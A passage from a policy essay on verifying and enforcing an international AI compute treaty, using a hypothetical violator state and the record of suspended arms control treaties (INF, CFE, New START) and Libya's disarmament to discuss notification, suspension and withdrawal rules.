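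The Board has also used a milder form of report. According to Findlay, it sent the cases of Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action. The number of cases is uncertain. Findlay counts eight by 2016, while VCDNP counted six in 2022, probably because the Board never formally found South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance.

### How strict the duty should be

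The main argument for mandatory notification is equal treatment. A committee that can choose which states to report will be tempted to spare its members' allies. Discretion can also damage a committee's credibility, as the 2026 report on Iran shows. Iran, Russia and China issued a statement calling the decision politicised and without legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association. They would probably have objected to any report, but one that followed the finding automatically would have looked less like a political choice.

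A strict duty to notify is also faster, and it helps officials who would rather not accuse anyone. A director-general who must send a notice can't offend Norland by choosing to send it. Small members without satellites or spies may have no other way to learn of a violation. In June 2025 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, argued that the Board would undermine its own role if it failed to act on a clear and prolonged case. A compute committee would undermine its role in the same way if it kept its findings to itself.

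The strongest arguments on the other side concern intelligence. The MIRI technical body would rely on governments for much of its information, and intelligence services commonly share secrets on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing them on. If a notice had to include the evidence, those services would stop supplying it. A notice might also expose an informant. If only six people had keys to Norland's warehouse, a sentence about what "an employee" saw there could identify the source. The MIRI draft treats the unauthorised disclosure of a whistleblower's identity as a violation in itself.

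Commercial secrets need protection too. Before approving a run, the MIRI technical body would see a company's training code and data, which would be valuable to competitors. The IAEA's experience is fairly reassuring. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues note that the agency still publishes regular, detailed reports. But with AI, a detailed account of how Norland trained a forbidden model could help other states do the same. The MIRI draft prohibits publishing research of that kind, so a non-compliance notice with too much technical detail might itself violate the treaty.

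Public notice can also make a settlement harder, because the accused government may find it humiliating to back down once a hundred governments know of the accusation. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, any of those governments with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions, and a notice might supply that evidence. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the nuclear system lets the agency ask a state for clarification at several steps.

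Most of these objections concern what a notice contains and when it goes out. A committee can tell its members that Norland had 5,000 undeclared chips without saying who counted them. But mandatory notification may not be enough, because officials who don't want to notify members can avoid making the finding that requires it, much as governments argued over a single word in 2003. The deadline should therefore run from a fact that inspectors have recorded, so that nobody can delay the notice by postponing a vote.

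Telling the treaty's members matters more than telling the Security Council. The United States and China can veto sanctions in the Council, but in most cases they can't stop another member that knows about the warehouse from refusing to sell chips to Norland. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only recommend measures against a state.

### A model notification clause

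The following clause is an original illustration and does not come from any published draft.

1. When inspectors record an undeclared cluster of more than 100 H100-equivalents, or a refusal of access beyond the treaty's time limit, the Director-General shall send the record to the accused state and the committee within 24 hours.
2. The accused state may reply in writing within 48 hours. If it admits inspectors, switches off the chips and lets inspectors seal them within the first 24 hours, it may reply within 14 days.
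3. Within 24 hours of the end of the period for reply, the Director-General shall notify all parties, whether or not the committee has made a finding. The notice shall state the provision concerned, the number of chips if known, whether they are still running, and any finding made. It shall include the state's reply.
4. If the committee finds non-compliance, the Director-General shall send the finding to all parties, the Security Council and the General Assembly within 24 hours.
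5. No notice shall identify an informant, reveal an intelligence method, give the exact location of a site, or disclose code, data or training methods. A party that supplied evidence may require the Director-General to withhold that evidence, but not the notice.
6. If the committee later rejects the accusation, the Director-General shall inform every recipient within 24 hours.

A state that cooperates has two weeks before the other members are told, and its chips can't do any more harm in that time. If it keeps its chips running, the other members hear within a few days. For example, if Norland started a run on the day the inspectors made their record and refused to stop, the other members would hear within four days, when the run had reached about 68% of the cap at 40% utilisation. If Norland had started two days earlier, the run would have just passed the cap by the time they heard.

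The clause leaves clusters of 100 H100s or fewer to ordinary consultation, because they would need at least 293 days to reach the cap. The treaty should follow the MIRI draft and count clusters that work on the same job as one cluster, to stop a state from splitting a project among small sites. The line about whether the chips are still running also gives other governments less reason to attack a site that inspectors have sealed.

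A state could use its right of reply to reveal secrets about its accuser, so the confidentiality rule has to apply to the reply as well. It could also use the 14 days to copy a model it had already trained.

If drafters added this clause to the MIRI agreement unchanged, the United States or China could probably still block a notice about itself by vetoing the technical body's decision to send it. The clause would work against those two states only if the treaty exempted notification from the veto.

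## Whether suspension brings a state back, and how it ends

Telling a hundred governments about Norland's warehouse is useful only if their response gets the warehouse opened. Supporters of reciprocal suspension expect a violator to return to compliance so that the other members will resume their obligations. Since 2007, governments have suspended obligations under three major arms control treaties, each with Russia on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. Russia did not return to full compliance with any of them.

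### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it, according to *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM. The dispute was about the 9M729, a cruise missile that American intelligence believed could fly more than 500 kilometres. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply.

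On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with immediate effect and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. According to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), it based the suspension on customary law and Russia's material breach, and the withdrawal on a treaty clause that let a state leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Trump, 2019) said the United States would withdraw unless Russia destroyed all the missiles that breached the treaty, their launchers and associated equipment within six months.

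President Putin responded by suspending Russia's participation too. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the American accusations unfounded and claimed that the United States had been violating the treaty since 1999, when it began testing certain combat drones (American Society of International Law). The treaty formally stayed in force until August, but neither government was observing it. Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* noted that Russia could now deploy the 9M729 without constraint, while the United States could speed up its own research on banned missiles. According to Esper's (2019) *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, Russia was still producing and fielding the missile when the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

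The United States may not have wanted the treaty back. PISM attributes the decision partly to China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned. A promise to resume a treaty puts little pressure on a violator if the state making the promise would rather be free of the treaty. The countries that depended on the treaty had no say in the decision. German Chancellor Angela Merkel called its collapse unavoidable after years of Russian violations, but complained that two other countries had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe".

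### The CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, it contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 of these weapons. The members adopted an updated version in 1999, but NATO states said they would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova.

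Russia suspended the original treaty on 12 December 2007, after 150 days' notice. It ended inspections and stopped sending detailed data and notifications. It continued to report overall totals as a sign of "good will", and it attended the treaty's consultative meetings until March 2015.

The treaty allowed withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, and Russia argued that this right must include the lesser right to suspend its participation temporarily. It did not claim that anyone had committed a material breach. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* records objections from six governments. The United States replied that the treaty had no suspension clause and that Russia's obligations "continue in force".

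NATO members waited four years before responding in kind. In November 2011, after new talks had failed, they stopped performing some of their obligations towards Russia. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands, for example, withheld data and notifications from Russia and refused its inspections "for as long as" it failed to perform its own obligations. They kept all their obligations to the other members, and the American and British notices specified that these included the limits on weapons. Britain said it hoped this would encourage Russia to return.

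The narrow response didn't bring Russia back, but it did preserve the treaty among the other members. In May 2023, more than fifteen years after Russia stopped carrying out the treaty, the other 29 members were still putting a lot of work into it, according to a comment by Graef quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. Members of a compute treaty could respond to Norland in the same way, by cutting it off from chips and technical data while they kept the training cap.

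The war in Ukraine ended this arrangement. Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left on 7 November. The same day, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023) said it would be unacceptable for the allies to remain constrained while Russia was not.

This time the United States suspended its obligations to every member. It cited a fundamental change of circumstances, a legal ground covered by Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, and so did many of its allies. These states had accepted limits on their own forces on the assumption that Russia would have limits too. They may have avoided the rule on breach because Russia had used its right to withdraw, and lawful withdrawal isn't a breach. Members of a compute treaty could make a similar claim if the United States or China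 left, even if no state had violated the treaty.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (The Republic). The Russian foreign ministry also accused the United States of a material breach. Before Russia would resume participation, Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia promised to keep to the limits on weapons.

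The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's suspension "legally invalid" and said Russia was still bound by the treaty. The United States took countermeasures rather than suspending the treaty itself. It had already stopped the twice-yearly data exchanges in March. From 1 June it also withheld daily notifications and missile test data, and it refused Russian inspections. It continued observing the treaty's limits and giving warning of missile launches, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

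Russia did not resume inspections, but it seems to have roughly kept to the limits. The American assessment for 2024 found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it, but had not exceeded it on a large scale. The United States had less evidence for that judgment without inspections.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the dispute unresolved. For the first time in decades, neither country had any limit on its nuclear weapons (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump first said the idea sounded good (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*), but he later rejected an extension and called for a new treaty. An American official told the Disarmament Conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power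 was no longer appropriate (RFE/RL). Russia said in February that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Fox News). The two countries reportedly agreed to keep talking (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*), but no successor treaty is known to have followed.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

Russia was the accused state in all three disputes, and its relations with the West got worse throughout, so the cases are closer to one long observation than to three separate ones. Russia was also the first to suspend in the CFE and New START cases. Those two cases therefore show how a state can use suspension to escape inspections, rather than whether suspension works as a penalty.

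The record also leaves out cases in which a government complied because it feared suspension. The Soviet Union, for example, agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar while the ABM Treaty stayed in force. States tend to suspend a treaty after warnings have failed, so the cases that end in suspension were probably the hardest to begin with.

Norland buys its chips abroad and has no nuclear weapons, so it might well give in where Russia did not. The three cases are more relevant to what the United States or China would do, since either could live without the treaty's benefits for years.

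The conditions for ending the suspensions also differed. In the INF case, Russia could have met the American demand by destroying a countable set of missiles. Under the CFE measures of 2011, it only had to resume its obligations. Putin's demand over Ukraine had nothing to do with American compliance with New START. None of these conditions was met, so a clear condition isn't enough to bring a state back. But a committee can at least reject demands unrelated to the treaty.

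### Libya

Libya, unlike Russia, agreed to return to compliance. On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. It gave IAEA inspectors unrestricted access, volunteered information, and acted as if it had already accepted the agency's wider inspection powers. American and British teams helped to dismantle the equipment.

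The IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance on 10 March 2004. In the resolution attached to Annan's *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004), the Board noted the past breach with concern but commended Libya's steps to correct it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Praises Libya for Disarmament Efforts* suggests the Board may have wanted to encourage other states to follow Libya's example.

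Libya began the repair almost twelve weeks before the finding, so the finding can't have caused it. Nobody had suspended any safeguards obligations either. Libya wanted to end American sanctions and its long isolation, and it could negotiate with governments that were able to offer both. It also had less to lose than Russia, since it had never built a nuclear weapon and most of its programme consisted of equipment that others could ship out. Libya's case supports a finding that leaves room for a deal, but it provides very little evidence about suspension.

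Even with this much cooperation, the case took years to close. The Board wanted the agency's staff to reach "a complete and coherent understanding" of Libya's past and present nuclear activities and to verify that its declarations were complete and correct. In September 2008, the agency finally reported that it could treat Libya as a routine case.

Libya's later history may discourage other governments from surrendering their chips. Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign, and North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its weapons.

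### What "resolved" could mean for compute

If a committee suspends Norland's rights "until the issue is resolved", Norland could claim that declaring the warehouse resolves it, while its neighbours might want every chip removed and every engineer questioned. The treaty, or the committee's decision, should therefore list what Norland has to do to regain its rights.

The chips are the easiest part. Norland could hand them over or move them to a monitored facility, and inspectors could count them against purchase records. Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware.

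Norland would also have to open its records, including electricity bills, job logs and code, so that inspectors could account for what the chips had done. A full accounting is difficult. At 40% of their rated speed, 5,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 200 days, so a 3% gap in the logs could hide a run as large as the training cap.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps. The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That protects researchers from foreign pressure, but they may be less frank with their own government's officials in the room.

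Finally, the committee would have to decide what happens to any model that Norland had trained. Article XI's list of measures mentions hardware but not models, though the list isn't exhaustive. Article XII's conditions for ending a military action have a similar gap. One of them is the verified surrender or destruction of the chip clusters, which Norland could meet while keeping a copy of the model.

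### Copies and know-how

Inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count chips. The INF Treaty's verifiers could at least have watched Russia destroy a known type of missile, but if Norland deletes a model in front of inspectors, they learn only that one copy is gone. They can search storage devices and check logs for large transfers, but an engineer may have carried a drive out of the building before anyone was looking.

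Taking the chips away might not make a hidden copy useless. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep undeclared have 1,280 in total. Norland could surrender all 5,000 chips and still run the model, though only for a small number of users.

The treaty's technical body might do better to hold a sealed copy of the model than to insist on total deletion. Its staff could test how dangerous the model was and compare it with any suspicious model found later. But a thief or a spy might steal the copy. If the first tests showed that the model was dangerous, the technical body would probably have to destroy the copy and accept the loss of evidence.

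Miotti's treaty draft addresses a simpler form of this problem. It would require each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan, which could include withdrawing online access to a dangerous model. That would stop people from using the model through its developer's servers, but it wouldn't affect anyone who already had a copy.

Norland's engineers would also remember how they trained the model. If they had learned to reach the same ability with a third of the operations, a second secret run would take the same chips about two days instead of six. A committee can keep track of those engineers and help them find other work, but it can't remove their knowledge. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They also cite a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical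 to frontier AI development, which is few enough to track.

So a committee that insisted on a full return to the earlier situation could never honestly restore Norland's rights. It would be more workable to require that Norland complete a fixed list of steps and that inspectors, with access to everything they ask for, find no sign of a remaining copy. Extra inspections could continue for several years afterward.

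### Four ways to end a suspension

Governments will sometimes disagree about whether Norland has met its conditions. The treaty has to specify what happens then, and that rule will influence how each side behaves from the start.

| How the suspension ends | Result of a deadlock | Who gains from the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes to restore | Suspension continues | Norland's rivals, and any state that the suspension released from the cap |
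| Inspectors certify compliance | Suspension continues until they are satisfied | The same states, especially if they hold evidence that the inspectors need |
| Automatic expiry unless the committee renews | Suspension ends | Norland and its allies |
| Staged restoration | Suspension stays at its current stage | Whichever side has already got what it most wanted |

Under the two-thirds rule described earlier, five of the fourteen other members can block a decision. Five rivals can therefore keep Norland's rights suspended indefinitely if restoring them requires a vote, while five friendly members can end the suspension if renewing it requires one. Under the MIRI draft, which has a two-member Council, the United States or China could probably do either alone.

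Frequent renewals also favour the violator. If each six-monthly renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the chance of six passing in a row would be only about 53%. Norland might wait for a renewal to fail rather than open its records.

Certification by inspectors is less open to bargaining, but it may require more certainty than anyone can provide. The OPCW began with that method for Syria and then replaced it with a vote, which restored Syria's rights while many questions were unresolved. Under *Article III* of the related treaty text, the Conference of the Parties elects the governments on the Executive Council, so those governments would face pressure from the wider membership. This pressure might help a state with many allies more than one with a good record.

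The best default for ending a suspension depends on what the committee has suspended. If it has released members from the training cap, the release should expire automatically, since a deadlocked committee would otherwise leave everyone free to train larger models. If it has cut off Norland's chip supply, the penalty should continue until inspectors certify that Norland has done what was required, because automatic expiry would reward stalling.

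Restoring benefits in stages could give Norland a reason to start complying, which it might never do if it had to meet every demand before getting anything back. It might regain cloud access for its hospitals once it had sealed the warehouse, chip deliveries once it had opened its records and let its staff be interviewed, and its vote after a year without new discrepancies. The order matters because if chip deliveries resumed first, Norland could stockpile chips and then refuse the interviews.

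### When suspension becomes permanent

In November 2023 the United States, France, Italy and Iceland said they had chosen to suspend the CFE Treaty, rather than leave it, because they wanted it to be able to operate again. Germany intended to keep to its national limits in the meantime, according to PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*. Some NATO members planned to continue inspections with like-minded partners, partly to maintain their skills. But Poland did not rule out leaving, and Kazakhstan suspended the treaty in December 2025. Graef concluded that Russia's withdrawal and the suspensions had effectively ended Europe's post-Cold War system of conventional arms control.

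"For as long as necessary" gives no test for when a suspension should end and no date for reconsidering it. The 2011 wording was better because the measures would lapse once Russia performed its obligations, but they still lasted twelve years. Another danger is that a treaty can expire while it is suspended, leaving nothing to restore. This happened with New START, whose expiry date didn't move when Russia suspended it. By the time it expired, there had been no inspections for more than five years, nearly three of them under the suspension.

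A suspended compute treaty would become outdated faster than a suspended treaty on tanks. Over three years, each state would miss about twelve updates of its chip register, and inspectors would have to search for the chips again. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a training run at the old cap would then produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the suspension began. Members would have to negotiate a new cap before they could resume, and companies that had trained larger models in the meantime would lobby against it.

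Drafters could reduce this risk by keeping registers and inspections in force during any suspension. They could also set a deadline, perhaps after a year, for members to restore the suspended obligations, replace them or openly end the treaty. A deadline might force an early collapse, but without one, governments could keep calling the treaty merely suspended when nobody observes it any more.

### Leaving while suspended

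A suspended state may decide to leave. *Article XV* of the related text requires it to claim that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording nearly identical to the INF Treaty's. During the 12-month notice period, it must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after leaving. It must also remove or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

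This makes lawful withdrawal expensive. At $30,000 each, Norland's 5,000 chips would have cost about $150 million, and the cost for the United States would be far higher. A violator would therefore probably prefer to remain a member in name and keep its chips at home, even with its rights suspended.

The INF case suggests a way around the notice period. The United States gave notice and suspended its obligations on the same day, so the treaty didn't restrain it during the six months in which it was still a party. A state that did this under a compute treaty might argue that its duty to give up its chips was suspended too. It could also borrow Russia's CFE argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend, and so escape the treaty's limits while keeping its chips. The drafters should state that no state may suspend the withdrawal duties and that the right to withdraw doesn't include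 a right to suspend.

The 12-month period is also too long. The text doesn't specify how early in the year the chips must be removed. At 40% of their rated speed, Norland's chips could perform computation equal to about 62 times the training cap before the deadline. Inspectors should seal the chips within days of the notice and decide their final destination later.

If Norland refused, the agency's inspectors could report it, but they have no police. Other members could stop selling it chips and impose sanctions. Under Article XV, a state's cooperation helps it avoid Protective Actions, which remain possible after it has left. That may be a serious threat to Norland, though North Korea left the NPT under comparable pressure and kept its weapons. If the United States or China gave notice, no other member could safely seize its data centres by force, so the departing government would have to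 dismantle its AI industry itself, just after deciding that the treaty threatened its supreme interests.
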